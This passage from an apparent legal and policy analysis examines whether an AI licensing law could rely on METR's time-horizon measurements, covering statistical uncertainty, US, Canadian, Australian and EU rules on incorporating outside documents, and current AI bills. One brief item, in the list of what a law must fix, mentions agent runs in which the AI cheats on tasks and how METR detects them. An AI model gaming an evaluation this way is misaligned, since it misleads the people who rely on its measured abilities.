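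Horizons at higher success rates are impractical to measure. Kwa estimated that measuring a 99% horizon would require about 300 very different tasks in each band of task lengths. The tasks would also have to be almost free of faults, because if 2% of them were broken, no model could score above 98% and every model would have a 99% horizon of zero.

Another option is to drop the fixed success percentage. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* defines the horizon as the longest task on which an AI is at least as reliable as the people METR timed. This definition has an obvious appeal for a lawmaker worried about machines outperforming people. Under it, the horizon doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for the 50% horizon over the same period. But this horizon is the point where the AI's reliability curve crosses the human one, and when the two curves are nearly parallel,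 a small change in either moves the crossing a long way. One version of the analysis is titled *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)*, which is about 845,000 years.

### How likely a wrong classification is

This uncertainty matters for the three-hour clause because the two measurements of GPT-5, 138 and 214 minutes, fall on either side of three hours. METR calculates its intervals by bootstrapping. It draws task families, tasks and runs at random from its data, with repeats allowed, refits the curve each time, and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

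To turn an interval into a probability, suppose that the true horizon follows a log-normal distribution, meaning that its logarithm follows the usual bell curve. A 95% interval then covers 1.96 standard deviations on each side of the centre. On TH1, GPT-5's interval was 68 to 281 minutes, so the standard deviation of the logarithm is

(ln 281 − ln 68) / (2 × 1.96) ≈ 0.36

The three-hour limit is (ln 180 − ln 138) / 0.36 ≈ 0.73 standard deviations above the central estimate of 138 minutes. Assuming a bell curve, the chance that the true horizon exceeds the limit is about 23%. On TH1.1, the interval was 117 to 480 minutes, which again gives a standard deviation of 0.36. The limit is then 0.48 standard deviations below the central estimate of 214 minutes, and the chance that the true horizon exceeds it is about 68%.

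A regulator using the central estimates would have exempted GPT-5 under TH1, with a 23% chance of being wrong, but required a licence for it under TH1.1, with a 32% chance of being wrong.

These percentages rest on a weak assumption. They treat a bootstrap interval, which describes how much the estimate would vary with a different draw of tasks and runs, as if it described how likely each value of the true horizon is. This amounts to assuming that, before the test, all horizons were equally plausible on the logarithmic scale. The TH1.1 interval also extends further above the central estimate than below it, and using only the lower half to set the standard deviation raises 68% to 71%. A systematic error matters more. Both intervals date from before the correction of March 2026, and if that correction lowered GPT-5's figure by 10%, the chance falls to 57%.

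A law could use one end of the interval instead of the centre, but with intervals this wide, the choice of end makes a large difference. A model would need a central estimate of about six hours if the lower end had to reach three hours, but only about an hour and a half if the upper end did. The legislature would in effect be deciding whether it is worse to miss a dangerous model or to burden a harmless one.

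The intervals are wide partly because few tasks were of the relevant length. shash42 (2025), in *How to game the METR plot*, counted only 14 between one and four hours in the original suite, and warned that their public topics made it easy for a developer to train for them, even by accident. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* criticizes METR's intervals for failing to separate GPT-4 from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which came out 15 months later and was plainly more capable. Kwa's note partly answers this by pointing out that models tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks, so METR can say which of two models is better with more confidence than their separate intervals suggest. That helps a law that ranks models, but not one that compares a single model with a fixed number of hours. Kwa also thinks it makes little sense to care whether a model is 10% or 20% above the previous best,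 but a difference that small can decide whether a model crosses a fixed limit.

### What a legal text has to fix

For two competent analysts to get the same figure for the same model, the law or a document it names has to settle seven things:

1. The tasks, including whether the public ones count.
2. The human time for each task. The text can adopt METR's recorded times or set rules for averaging, for failed attempts and for tasks that nobody has finished.
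3. The scaffold. METR chooses among several for each model, including Claude Code and Codex, the coding tools of Anthropic and OpenAI.
4. The token budget, which is the amount of text the agent may read and write during a task. METR sets a limit and checks afterwards whether it was sufficient, so the law needs either a number or someone to decide what is sufficient.
5. The treatment of runs in which the agent cheats. METR finds suspicious runs with language models, keyword searches and manual checks. The text has to define cheating and state whether such a run counts as a failure or has to be repeated.
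6. The statistical model. This covers the success probability, the shape of the curve, whether all AIs share a slope, any penalty in the fit, and the weight of each task. METR reduces the weight of tasks from large families, for example.
7. The use of the central estimate or one end of the confidence interval. If the law uses an end, it also has to give the confidence level and the way to calculate the interval.

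## What the rules of lawmaking say about static and dynamic references

A lawmaker could write out all seven choices, but would more likely refer to a document that contains most of them. Whether the reference can follow later versions of the document depends mainly on who is making the law. A US federal agency must name a fixed edition. Congress can name a fixed edition or let the reference follow later versions, within constitutional limits that the courts have set. Canada, Australia and the European Union each set different limits.

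### The approval procedure for US agencies

Federal agencies have had to publish their regulations in one place, the Federal Register, since 1935. According to Bremer, Congress imposed the duty after the Supreme Court heard a case in which an agency had tried to enforce regulations that did not exist. Under the current version, section 552(a)(1) of title 5 of the US Code, an agency cannot hold people to material it should have published but didn't, unless they actually knew of it in time. An outside document counts as published if it is reasonably available to the people affected and the Director of the Federal Register has approved the reference.

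Without that approval the reference has no legal force. In 1977 a federal appeals court held that a document the Environmental Protection Agency had meant to incorporate was not a valid part of the agency's regulations, because the agency had neither published the document nor followed the incorporation procedure.

The procedure is set out in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Incorporation by Reference* (2018), usually cited as 1 CFR part 51:

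1. When the agency proposes a rule, it summarises the outside document in the preamble and explains how interested people can get a copy. This duty dates from the Office of the Federal Register's *Incorporation by Reference* (2014).
2. At least 20 working days before submitting the final rule for publication, the agency sends the Director a written request, the draft rule and a copy of the document.
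3. The rule itself must give the document's title, date, edition, author, publisher and identification number. It must also state that the document is a requirement and where people can examine it.
4. The Director answers within 20 working days of receiving a complete request. If an agency submits a final rule without approval, the Office of the Federal Register sends it back.

Under Part 51, approval covers only one edition, and "future amendments or revisions of the publication are not included." To adopt a later edition, the agency must publish a notice of the change, amend its regulation, file a copy of the new edition and inform the Director in writing. Amending the regulation normally means proposing the change, inviting public comments and answering them.

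A federal agency could therefore issue only the static form of the example clause, not the dynamic form, and only if the material the clause named was eligible for incorporation by reference.

METR's written method is the easiest part to incorporate. The January 2026 post has a title, an author and a date, and the analysis code is public. The Office of the Federal Register's *IBR Handbook* (2018) allows open-source code if the agency identifies the version. The wording could still cause trouble because METR's papers are research reports describing what METR did, not instructions for others to follow. Bremer found that agencies may be unable to enforce a document as they intended if its language is only advisory. The agency would have to specify which parts of the method are mandatory.

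METR's task suite would almost certainly fail to qualify for incorporation, because an agency may incorporate only published material and must let the public examine a copy, and most of METR's tasks are secret. Filing the tasks would let developers train on them. If the Director refuses approval, the agency can make the material mandatory only by printing it in the regulation, which would expose the tasks just as much.

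METR's published figures are on a web page that it keeps updating. Incorporation is limited to one edition of a publication, which would exclude such a page. Under the 2018 handbook, the Director also would not approve a third-party website or one with dynamically generated content, but the Office of the Federal Register's *Incorporation by Reference Handbook* (2023) has since replaced that edition. An agency could incorporate a dated copy of the page, but the copy would have no figures for later models.

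A fixed edition can still rely on things that change. METR ran the TH1.1 tests in Inspect, whose developers can release new versions, so specifying the date of METR's document does not specify the version of Inspect. Bremer found that such secondary references are fairly common. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) proposed incorporating a standard on combustible dust that required compliance with 36 others, which in turn referred to more. The Office of the Federal Register does not check for secondary references and takes no position on their legal effect. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission decided that the standards cited inside an engineering standard it had incorporated were not binding. On that view, a developer could comply with METR's January method using any release of Inspect. The effect on a time horizon would probably be small, since METR found little difference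 even between Inspect and the software it used before.

### Why the rule does not bind Congress

Part 51 does not bind Congress. The Office of the Federal Register issued it under section 552 of the Administrative Procedure Act, which excludes Congress from its definition of an agency, and a regulation cannot limit what Congress puts in a later statute. Part 51 also does not apply to state legislatures and state agencies, which follow their states' constitutions and procedural laws.

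Bremer gives several reasons for holding agencies to fixed editions. People can find out what the law requires on a given day, and the public can comment on each change. The agency also has to judge each new edition for itself, because a new version of a standard may not serve the public interest even if the last one did. These are also reasons for Congress to be careful, but it can decide that keeping up with a private standard matters more.

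Congress has done something close to that for consumer products. Bremer describes three statutes, all administered by the Consumer Product Safety Commission, that each made a private standard binding and set a special procedure for revisions. One of the standards, for toys, comes from the standards body ASTM International, and the other two come from the American National Standards Institute (ANSI).

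| Product | What the commission does about a revision | Result if the commission does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Toys | May reject it within 90 days if it does not improve safety | The revision takes effect 180 days after ASTM's notice |
| All-terrain vehicles | Must propose a rule within 120 days, covering changes reasonably related to safe performance, and finish it within another 180 | The old version stays in force |
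| Pool and spa drain covers | Adopts it after 30 days' public notice if it is in the public interest | The old version stays in force |

The toy procedure is the closest to a dynamic reference, because a revision becomes law unless the commission objects. Suppose an AI statute had copied it and METR had given notice of TH1.1 on 29 January 2026. The regulator would have had until 29 April to reject the new version, which would otherwise have taken effect on 28 July. OpenAI would have had six months to prepare for GPT-5's move above three hours, whereas the dynamic form of the example clause would have given it no time. The delay would also have applied to the correction of 3 March, which would have taken effect only on 30 August, so for almost six months the law would have used a curve that METR knew to be wrong.

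### Outdated references and how agencies work around them

Bremer's account of how references go out of date is based on interviews with officials at 12 federal agencies and with several standards bodies. Bremer conducted the study for the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that advises on agency procedure. The conference based its Recommendation 2011-5, printed in its *Adoption of Recommendations* (2012), on the study, so the recommendation is not independent confirmation. Still, officials at different agencies described the same difficulty, and OSHA wrote in 2009 that the standards in its rules quickly became out of date and that employers had trouble complying once the old editions were hard to obtain.

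A static AI rule could have the same problem. If METR stopped maintaining the TH1.1 tasks after moving to TH2, a developer might find that nobody could run the test the law required. The Office of the Federal Register believes it can revoke approval of a document that is no longer reasonably available, but it had never done so when Bremer wrote, and revocation would still leave the rule without a test.

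Agencies often deal with outdated references by excusing people who follow the newer edition. The Coast Guard can approve equipment built to a newer standard if the manufacturer shows that it performs at least as well. OSHA can record a "de minimis" violation, one with no direct effect on safety, though the employer still gets a citation. Other agencies don't enforce the old requirement. The Administrative Conference advises agencies to publish the principles they use to make such exceptions.

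These exceptions suit a standard for cranes or life jackets, where a product that meets the new edition is usually at least as safe. They would help much less with a licensing threshold, because an agency can excuse someone from a duty but cannot use its discretion to impose one. If the incorporated method puts a model at 185 minutes and a later correction puts it at 170, the agency could choose not to demand a licence. But it could not use GPT-5's higher figure on TH1.1 to demand a licence under a rule tied to TH1. As METR's tests become better at measuring strong models, a legislature should worry more about the second situation.

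An agency can also speed up the amendment itself by publishing a direct final rule, which takes effect on a stated date unless anyone files an adverse comment. The Federal Aviation Administration generally allows 60 days for comments. The Administrative Conference recommends the procedure for uncontroversial updates, and the pipeline safety agency's rules expressly allow it for new editions of technical standards. But OpenAI would have had a strong reason to file an adverse comment on an update to TH1.1, because the update would have brought GPT-5 under the licensing rule. METR's March correction would have been a better candidate for this procedure, since it fixed an acknowledged mistake and lowered the horizons of the strongest models.

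Some agencies reduce the work by following a revision while it is under way. Staff of the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission take part in the meetings of the North American Energy Standards Board, whose standards the commission incorporates, so a new edition rarely surprises them. METR revises its method in-house, so a regulator would need a separate agreement to see changes that early.

The conference advises against putting the reference in non-binding guidance, although that would make it easy to update. An agency may be unable to punish someone who ignores guidance. If it treats the guidance as binding anyway, it has avoided the public comment that a regulation requires.

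The conference proposes that Congress create a shorter procedure. Anyone interested could petition the agency to adopt a new edition, identifying the changes and giving information on their costs and benefits. The agency would publish the petition, take comments and issue the final rule if it found the update beneficial and consistent with the regulation's purpose. The agency would weigh any objections, but they would not automatically stop the update. METR's before-and-after figures for 14 models would supply much of what such a petition needs, but not the figures for models that METR had left out.

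### The preference for consensus standards

Federal policy also favours private technical standards that voluntary consensus bodies have developed or adopted. The National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act of 1995 directs agencies to use these standards unless doing so would be unlawful or impractical. The Office of Management and Budget's *OMB Circular A-119* (2016) explains how agencies should apply the act. A consensus body must have five attributes: openness, balance, due process, an appeals process and consensus.

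Openness means that interested parties can take part in developing the standard on equal terms. METR is open in a narrower way. It explains its changes, and its researchers debate critics in public, as Kwa and Barry did with Moss, but those critics have no part in deciding what changes.

Balance requires that a broad range of interests be involved and that none dominate. METR's staff decide what counts as a good task and when to change the suite, without representatives of AI developers, their customers or the government.

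According to the circular, as quoted in Walls & Ceilings' *Alternatives to LEED*, due process includes notice of meetings, time to review drafts, access to other participants' objections and an impartial way of resolving conflicts. METR announced both TH1.1 and the March correction as finished changes, apparently without first circulating a draft for objections.

An appeals process must deal impartially with complaints about procedure. Someone who thinks METR has timed a task badly can write to METR or publish a criticism, but cannot appeal to an independent panel. Consensus means general agreement, though not necessarily unanimity, after objections have been fairly considered. METR can revise its method without any outsider's agreement.

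METR's method thus meets only part of the openness requirement and none of the other four. That is normal for a research group and has some advantages. METR could correct its curve in March without waiting for a committee, and AI companies had no vote on a test of their own products, as they would have had on a balanced committee.

An antitrust case in the antivirus industry shows how hard it can be to establish balance in such a committee. NSS Labs, which tests security software, sued the Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization, whose principal members include the software maker Symantec. The organisation argued that, as a standards body, it had statutory protection from the strictest form of antitrust liability. Competition Policy International (2019) reported that the Justice Department opposed dismissing that part of the case because whether the organisation qualified was an open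 question of fact. The statute, like the circular, requires openness, balance, due process, appeals and consensus.

Failing these criteria would not disqualify METR's method, because the 1995 act creates a preference for consensus standards, not a ban on others. The Office of the Federal Register treats both kinds alike when it approves references. An agency would have to explain why no consensus standard would do, which should be easy if no consensus body has a comparable test. The agency could also point out that the circular, as ASTM summarises it, encourages agencies to consider a standard's technical quality and whether its author keeps it up to date. METR does keep its method up to date, although part 51 prevents an agency from adopting the updates automatically.

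The act covers standards that a consensus body has "adopted" as well as those it has developed, so such a body could take METR's written method through its own procedure. The resulting standard would have numbered editions and a right of appeal, but it would change more slowly, and the body would have to decide what to do about the secret tasks.

### Canada, Australia and the European Union

Canadian regulators, unlike US agencies, can make dynamic references to outside documents. The Parliament of Canada's *An Act to amend the Statutory Instruments Act* (2015) allows a regulation to incorporate an outside body's document either as it exists on a particular date or as its author amends it. Canadian lawyers call the second, dynamic kind of reference "ambulatory". The act generally allows a regulation to incorporate a document that the regulator wrote itself only in limited cases, such as when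 the document merely elaborates on the regulation and the reference is to a fixed date. Without these limits, a regulator could change its own rules without going through the procedure for making regulations.

One provision fits the time horizon unusually well. According to the Department of Justice Canada's published text, a regulation may also incorporate "an index, rate or number" that an outside person or body establishes, including as it varies from time to time. When Parliament was considering the bill, a witness gave the consumer price index as the example, according to openparliament.ca. Statistics Canada, a government agency, publishes that index, and the witness stressed how easily people can find it. The wording also covers METR's published figure, so a Canadian regulation could refer to it directly if Parliament had given the regulator power over AI licensing. The regulation would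 still need a rule for models that METR had not measured.

A regulator that uses this power must keep the incorporated material accessible, and the Department of Justice Canada's *Incorporation by Reference in Regulations Act* protects people from punishment under material that does not meet this requirement. A regulator can meet it much more easily with a published number than with a secret task suite.

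Australia has the opposite default. Under section 14 of the Legislation Act 2003, a regulation may incorporate an outside document as it exists when the regulation commences or as it existed earlier. It may not incorporate the document with later changes unless the authorising act shows a contrary intention. The section allows dynamic references to acts and to regulations that Parliament can disallow, since Parliament keeps control of those. An Australian regulator could follow METR's revisions only if Parliament had authorised this when it created the licensing scheme. This is more flexible than the US rule because the section provides for exceptions, and many Australian acts make them.

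The European Union mostly avoids making private standards compulsory. For many products, EU law sets general requirements, and the European Commission asks one of three recognised standards bodies (CEN, CENELEC or ETSI) to write the technical details. If the Commission finds the "harmonised standard" satisfactory, it publishes a reference to it in the Official Journal. Authorities must then presume that a product built to the standard meets the legal requirements the standard covers, but manufacturers can also prove compliance in other ways. A revised edition carries no such presumption until the Commission publishes a new reference. Member states and the European Parliament can formally object to a standard.

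This gives a public body control over each edition without the full procedure for amending a law. METR is not one of the three bodies, so its method could enter the system only if one of them adopted it in answer to a Commission request. A harmonised standard helps companies show that they have met an existing duty by giving them a presumption of compliance. That presumption cannot determine who has the duty, which is how the example clause uses a measurement. The EU would therefore have to put the three-hour threshold in the legislation itself, as the EU AI Act does with its threshold for computing power.

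### What the texts leave to the courts

These texts are clearer about what a regulator may do than about what a legislature may do. If a US agency's rule said only "METR's method", without a date, the Office of the Federal Register should refuse to approve it, and in Australia section 14 would rule out reading it to include later revisions. If Congress used the same words in a statute, neither part 51 nor section 552 would determine whether they meant the method as it stood at enactment or the current one. A court would have to infer the answer from the rest of the statute and its purpose.

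It is also unclear whether METR's figure is part of the rule at all. A regulator could argue that its regulation fixes the whole test, so a later measurement is only evidence about a particular model, like a laboratory's reading of the lead content of a toy. The Office of the Federal Register asks whether people need the outside material to understand or comply with the regulation. That seems true of a developer who must look up METR's figure to know whether it needs a licence, but a court might accept the comparison with a laboratory if the tasks, scaffold and scoring were all fixed. The comparison is much weaker if METR can change the tasks or decide which suspicious runs count as failures, because METR is then helping to decide what "three hours" means.

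Part 51 doesn't bind Congress, but the Constitution may still limit its power to let a private group revise a licensing threshold. Even a statute that clearly adopted every future METR method could be challenged as an unconstitutional private delegation, meaning that it gave a non-governmental body the power to determine what the law requires.

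## What current AI laws and bills refer to

As of December 2026, the main laws and bills on advanced AI models determine whom they cover mostly by the computing power used to train a model and by the developer's revenue or spending. None of them mentions METR or uses a time horizon. Several AI laws do refer to other outside documents, but mainly to give companies a defence or to guide how they manage risk.

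### References that trigger duties and references that offer a defence

The example clause uses METR's figure as the trigger for its licence requirement, which applies to a model at 181 minutes but not to one at 179. A law can also use an outside document to help a company it already covers. The law might excuse a company that followed the document, or direct a court to consider the document when judging whether the company took reasonable care.

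Colorado's AI Act of 2024 required companies that use AI for important decisions about people, such as hiring or lending, to run a reasonable risk management programme. Reasonableness was judged partly against the "latest version" of the AI Risk Management Framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency. A company that found and fixed its own violation also had a defence if it otherwise complied with that framework or a comparable one.

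The words "latest version" make this a dynamic reference. NIST, which writes the framework, is a public body, so the reference avoids the problem of private delegation, but Colorado still gave up control of the content. In July 2025 the Trump administration's AI Action Plan called for NIST to remove references to diversity, equity and inclusion from the framework, although the Colorado act targeted discrimination. The act appears never to have taken effect. The legislature postponed it from February to 30 June 2026 and then, in May, passed a narrower replacement that takes effect in January 2027.

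Texas's Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in effect since January 2026, has a similar defence. It protects a company that discovers its own violation through an internal review, if the company substantially complies with the "most recent version" of NIST's profile for generative AI or with another recognised framework. This is also a dynamic reference, and the statute again defines who is covered.

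If Texas had referred to METR's most recent method instead, OpenAI might have had to repeat its internal measurements to keep the defence when METR's revision raised GPT-5's horizon from 138 to 214 minutes. The revision would not have brought any company under the law, and Texas would still have had to prove a violation if OpenAI had kept using the old method. Under the example clause, however, the new figure alone can make a lawful release unlawful. A dynamic reference is therefore less risky in a defence than in a trigger.

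The difference is partly one of degree, because a defence can become almost compulsory if every cautious company relies on it. Under the EU AI Act, for example, developers of the most capable models can rely on an approved code of practice to show compliance, and once harmonised standards exist, following them will create a presumption of compliance. Developers may use other means, but must then persuade the European Commission that those means are adequate.

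### Computing power as the trigger

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of "frontier models", which it defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations (individual calculations), including those used in later fine-tuning. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have additional duties, such as publishing a framework for managing catastrophic risks. A 2026 amendment brought New York's RAISE Act close to California's text, with the same two thresholds. The act takes effect in January 2027.

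Three federal proposals use a threshold of more than 10²⁶ "integer or floating-point operations" to define the models they cover. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) in September 2025. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) as a discussion draft in June 2026. In July they turned one part of it into a bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), or H.R. 9925, as the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* reported.

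This trigger has practical advantages over a time horizon. A developer can estimate the computing power needed to train a model before training starts, without waiting for an outside evaluator, and the number stays the same when someone adds tasks to a test suite.

However, computing power measures the resources used to train a model rather than what the model can do. A developer with better algorithms may get the same abilities from fewer operations, so the law would not cover a model as dangerous as those it does cover. This is the main reason to want a capability measure, and drafters have mostly dealt with the problem by letting someone change the computing threshold.

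| Law or bill | Trigger | Kind of reference | Who can change the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations, with more duties above $500 million in annual revenue | Static | The legislature, after yearly recommendations from a state agency |
| EU AI Act | Presumption at 10²⁵ operations, or a Commission decision | Partly left to the Commission | The Commission, unless the European Parliament or the Council objects |
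| FRONTIER Act | 10²⁶ operations, with more duties for developers above set levels of revenue and spending | Partly left to an agency | An under secretary of commerce, who can only raise the numbers |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | 10²⁶ operations | Static unless Congress approves a new definition | The Secretary of Energy proposes and Congress approves |

### How the triggers can change

California's legislature keeps the power to decide whether to update the law's definitions of a frontier model and of the developers the law covers. The state's Department of Technology must make a recommendation by 1 January 2027 and every year after that. The department must consider, among other things, whether a developer can tell before training or release that the law will apply, how complicated it is to find out, and whether outsiders can verify the answer.

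A METR time horizon would do badly on the first of these points, because a developer cannot know it before METR has tested the finished model. It would do better on the last, since METR publishes its code and raw results, although outsiders cannot run most of the tasks. The department could still use time horizons as evidence that 10²⁶ operations is too high or too low. A revision by METR would then affect the department's advice, but the law would not change until the legislature acted.

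The FRONTIER Act would give an agency more power, but only to raise thresholds. The Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, a post the bill would create, "may by regulation increase" the thresholds for computing power, revenue and AI spending. The aim is to cover only the models and developers that present catastrophic risk, taking account of "advances in algorithmic and hardware efficiency". But if better algorithms make a dangerous model possible with 5 × 10²⁵ operations, the under secretary could not lower the computing threshold to cover it. The under secretary also could not replace that threshold with one measured in hours, because the power extends only to the existing quantities.

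Under the bill, a new threshold takes effect at least 180 days after publication and applies only to obligations that arise from then on. METR's January revision would have caused fewer problems for GPT-5 under a similar rule.

A reference can also go wrong within a single document. The sponsors' published text numbers its definitions (1) to (22), but the power to raise the computing threshold refers to "subsection (l) of section 2", which does not exist. Definition 12 is the right one and *l* is the twelfth letter of the alphabet, so a court would probably read the reference as intended.

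Under the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, the Secretary of Energy may propose a completely new definition of the systems it covers. The definition has no effect until "a joint resolution approving the rule is enacted into law", which normally requires both houses of Congress and the president's signature. The secretary could therefore propose replacing the threshold of 10²⁶ operations with a three-hour time horizon. But if the proposal specified the January 2026 method, moving to TH2 would require another proposal and another act of Congress. Congress would keep full control, but the measure could become years out of date.

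A developer whose system meets the bill's trigger must take part in a federal testing programme and supply whatever material the secretary requests, which may include the model's code and training data. It may not release the system unless it complies, and the fine is at least $1 million a day. A mistaken classification would be expensive, which may help explain why the bill uses a number that developers can calculate themselves.

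### Capability tests in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act comes closest to using a capability measure as a trigger. Under Article 55, developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" have extra duties, including evaluating the model and reporting serious incidents. Under Article 51, a model falls into this class if it has high-impact capabilities, which the Commission evaluates with "appropriate technical tools and methodologies, including indicators and benchmarks". The act presumes that a model has such capabilities above 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American figure, but the developer can argue that its model is an exception.

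The Commission can also place a model in the class by its own decision, using the criteria in Annex XIII. These include the number of parameters (the values a model learns in training), the size of the training data and the number of business users. They also include benchmarks and evaluations of what the model can do, including its "level of autonomy". A METR time horizon could count as evidence under these criteria without any change to the act, but it would be one factor among several, and the Commission would have to reach its own conclusion. If METR later revised the figure, the model's classification would stay the same until the Commission reconsidered it.

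The Commission could go further under Article 51(3), which lets it amend the thresholds and "supplement benchmarks and indicators" as the technology develops. It would do so through delegated acts, which are rules that take effect unless the European Parliament or the Council, which represents the member states, objects within three months. Either can extend that period by another three months. If the Commission added a three-hour time horizon this way, the result would closely resemble the example clause, and the Commission would have to choose between naming one edition of METR's method and following its revisions.

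### Private methods in the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act would give private methods a large role in checking the biggest developers, although it doesn't use capability tests to decide whom it covers. It would require "very large" developers to hire an independent verification organisation (IVO) to assess whether they are doing enough about catastrophic risk. These are developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years.

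To get a licence, an IVO must submit a plan that includes "the benchmarks, technologies, metrics, and methodologies the applicant proposes using" and explains how these will "keep pace with technological and organizational changes". The under secretary approves the plan only if every element is adequate, and must revoke the licence if the "evolution of technology renders the IVO's methods obsolete". METR could apply for a licence if it met the independence requirements, or another applicant could include METR's time horizon in its plan.

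The bill would probably allow an IVO's plan to include a dynamic reference that an agency could not put in its own regulation. Part 51 requires a fixed edition when a federal rule incorporates a document, but an IVO's plan isn't a rule. The plan could therefore provide for using whatever version of METR's method is current. The bill doesn't state whether each revision would need fresh approval. The agency's regulations would have to settle that, and they should, because otherwise the method could change after the agency approved it.

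A revised measurement could have quick consequences under this scheme. Suppose an IVO had relied on GPT-5's TH1 figure of 138 minutes when it found OpenAI's precautions adequate, and METR then revised the figure to 214 minutes. If the IVO concluded that its earlier finding no longer held, it would have seven days to send a supplemental report to the government and OpenAI. OpenAI would have seven days to respond to the IVO in writing. The new figure would start a review, but a person would have to decide that it mattered, which gives some protection against revisions that reflect only a change in method.

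The risk of leaving the details to an agency is that it may take a long time. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) cites a 2022 law on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure. Four years after Congress passed it, companies still had no settled definition of the incidents they had to report. The FRONTIER Act sets a 180-day deadline for the rules on IVOs, including minimum requirements for their assessments, but a deadline doesn't ensure that the agency can settle on how to measure the risks.

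The bill also mentions methods in its section on emergency orders. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. If the secretary "has published methods bearing on the finding", the government must first prepare a technical assessment that applies them. A provisional order, which lasts up to 45 days, doesn't require the assessment first. The secretary could publish METR's procedure as one of these methods and change it later without amending the statute. The bill requires only a report to Congress, at least twice a year, that describes any changes. But the secretary could decline to adopt METR's next revision, so a public official would keep control of the method.

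A more modest provision in the June draft would task the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's AI testing body, with "cataloging existing artificial intelligence metrics and evaluation methodologies utilized in industry and academia" and then testing how well they work. Time horizons would be an obvious entry. A government test of METR's method could help a later legislature decide whether to rely on it, but listing it in the catalog would impose no duty on anyone.

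### Thresholds that developers choose for themselves

METR's figure could gain legal force less visibly, through the risk frameworks that developers must write. Under the FRONTIER Act, a large developer must identify the "risk thresholds utilized by such developer" to judge whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk. It must also describe how it incorporates "widely-accepted national, international, and industry approaches, best practices, frameworks, and methods". The bill names no document and does not define "widely-accepted", so the content of this requirement can change with industry practice.

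The developer must then comply with the framework it has published or face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, with each day counted separately. If OpenAI's framework required extra safeguards for any model with a METR horizon above three hours, a revision by METR could require OpenAI to add them, even though the statute doesn't mention METR. OpenAI would choose whether the reference was static or dynamic. It could also rewrite the framework if it published a justification within 30 days of any material change.

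California's SB 53 already requires large developers to publish such a framework and penalises them if they don't follow it. A dynamic reference to METR in a developer's framework could therefore have legal consequences there today. This is less troubling than the example clause because the developer has consented to the measure and can withdraw from it. But it also gives the public less protection, because the developer could drop METR's method when the figures became inconvenient.

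### The phrase closest to a time horizon

The Hawley–Blumenthal bill's definition of "artificial superintelligence" includes the ability to "operate autonomously and effectively for long stretches of time in open-ended environments". The bill does not specify a number of hours or a method of measurement. METR's time horizon would be a poor measure of this ability, since it is based on human working time and not on how long an agent can run alone.

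The bill does not make a developer's duties depend on whether its system meets this definition. The testing programme would help Congress judge whether AI systems could reach superintelligence, and would develop options for government oversight if that seemed likely. The Secretary of Energy would also have to recommend a permanent system of oversight, including "certification procedures, licensing requirements, and regulatory oversight structures". That work could lead to a licence based on measured capability, but creating one would require another law.

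### Proposals from AI companies

The companies' own proposals more readily cite capability as the reason for coverage, but they don't specify how to measure it. In June, Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework (2026) proposed covering models with "strong enough capabilities to pose catastrophic risks". In practice, coverage would again depend on computing power and money. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, the rules would apply above 10²⁵ operations to developers with over $500 million in AI revenue or over $1 billion in yearly research spending.

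OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint relies on a government evaluation before release. The Institute for Security and Technology notes that the evaluator could not block a release, and that a developer could go ahead if the government missed its deadline. The blueprint gives much more detail on how federal law should override state law than on how to measure a model.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published five principles for legislation on 30 November (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*). They are not bill text, so they contain no operative reference to classify as static or dynamic. But *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one. A statute based on this proposal would need a test of "much stronger". Computing power is a weak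 test of that, and a drafter looking for a published measure of capability could easily choose METR's.

### State licences and the limits of the search

If Congress passed the FRONTIER Act as introduced, a state probably could not enact the example clause. The bill would bar states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers in several areas, including requirements related to catastrophic risk that developers obtain "certification, attestation, registration, accreditation, or other approval" before releasing a model. States could still regulate their own purchases of AI, so a state could refuse to buy a model above a METR threshold. The June draft would also override state laws on AI development, but for only three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The July bill sets no such limit.

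Neither federal bill is close to becoming law. The FRONTIER Act went to two House committees on 23 July and had not moved further by early September. That month Hawley and Blumenthal pressed for a vote on their bill, but Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, reported that the House Speaker had signalled no action on AI before the election recess. Any bill not passed before the current Congress ends in January 2027 will have to be reintroduced.

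The finding that no law or bill uses a time horizon is most certain for the FRONTIER Act and the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, because it is based on their full texts. For the June draft, it covers only the definitions and the testing center's duties. Colorado's 2024 act and the EU AI Act both predate METR's measure. For Texas, California and New York, the finding is based on the main provisions described here, without a word-by-word search of the amended statutes.

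This section does not cover every AI bill. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* lists similar measures in Illinois, Michigan and Massachusetts, and finds that the state texts share a focus on publishing safety frameworks. That focus makes a trigger based on METR's method unlikely in them but doesn't rule one out. In September, Gold's *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (2026) reported that senators from both parties might soon introduce another bill. An agency's guidance or a government contract could also refer to METR, and a search of statutes and bills would not find either.

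## What courts have decided about laws that follow a private body's revisions

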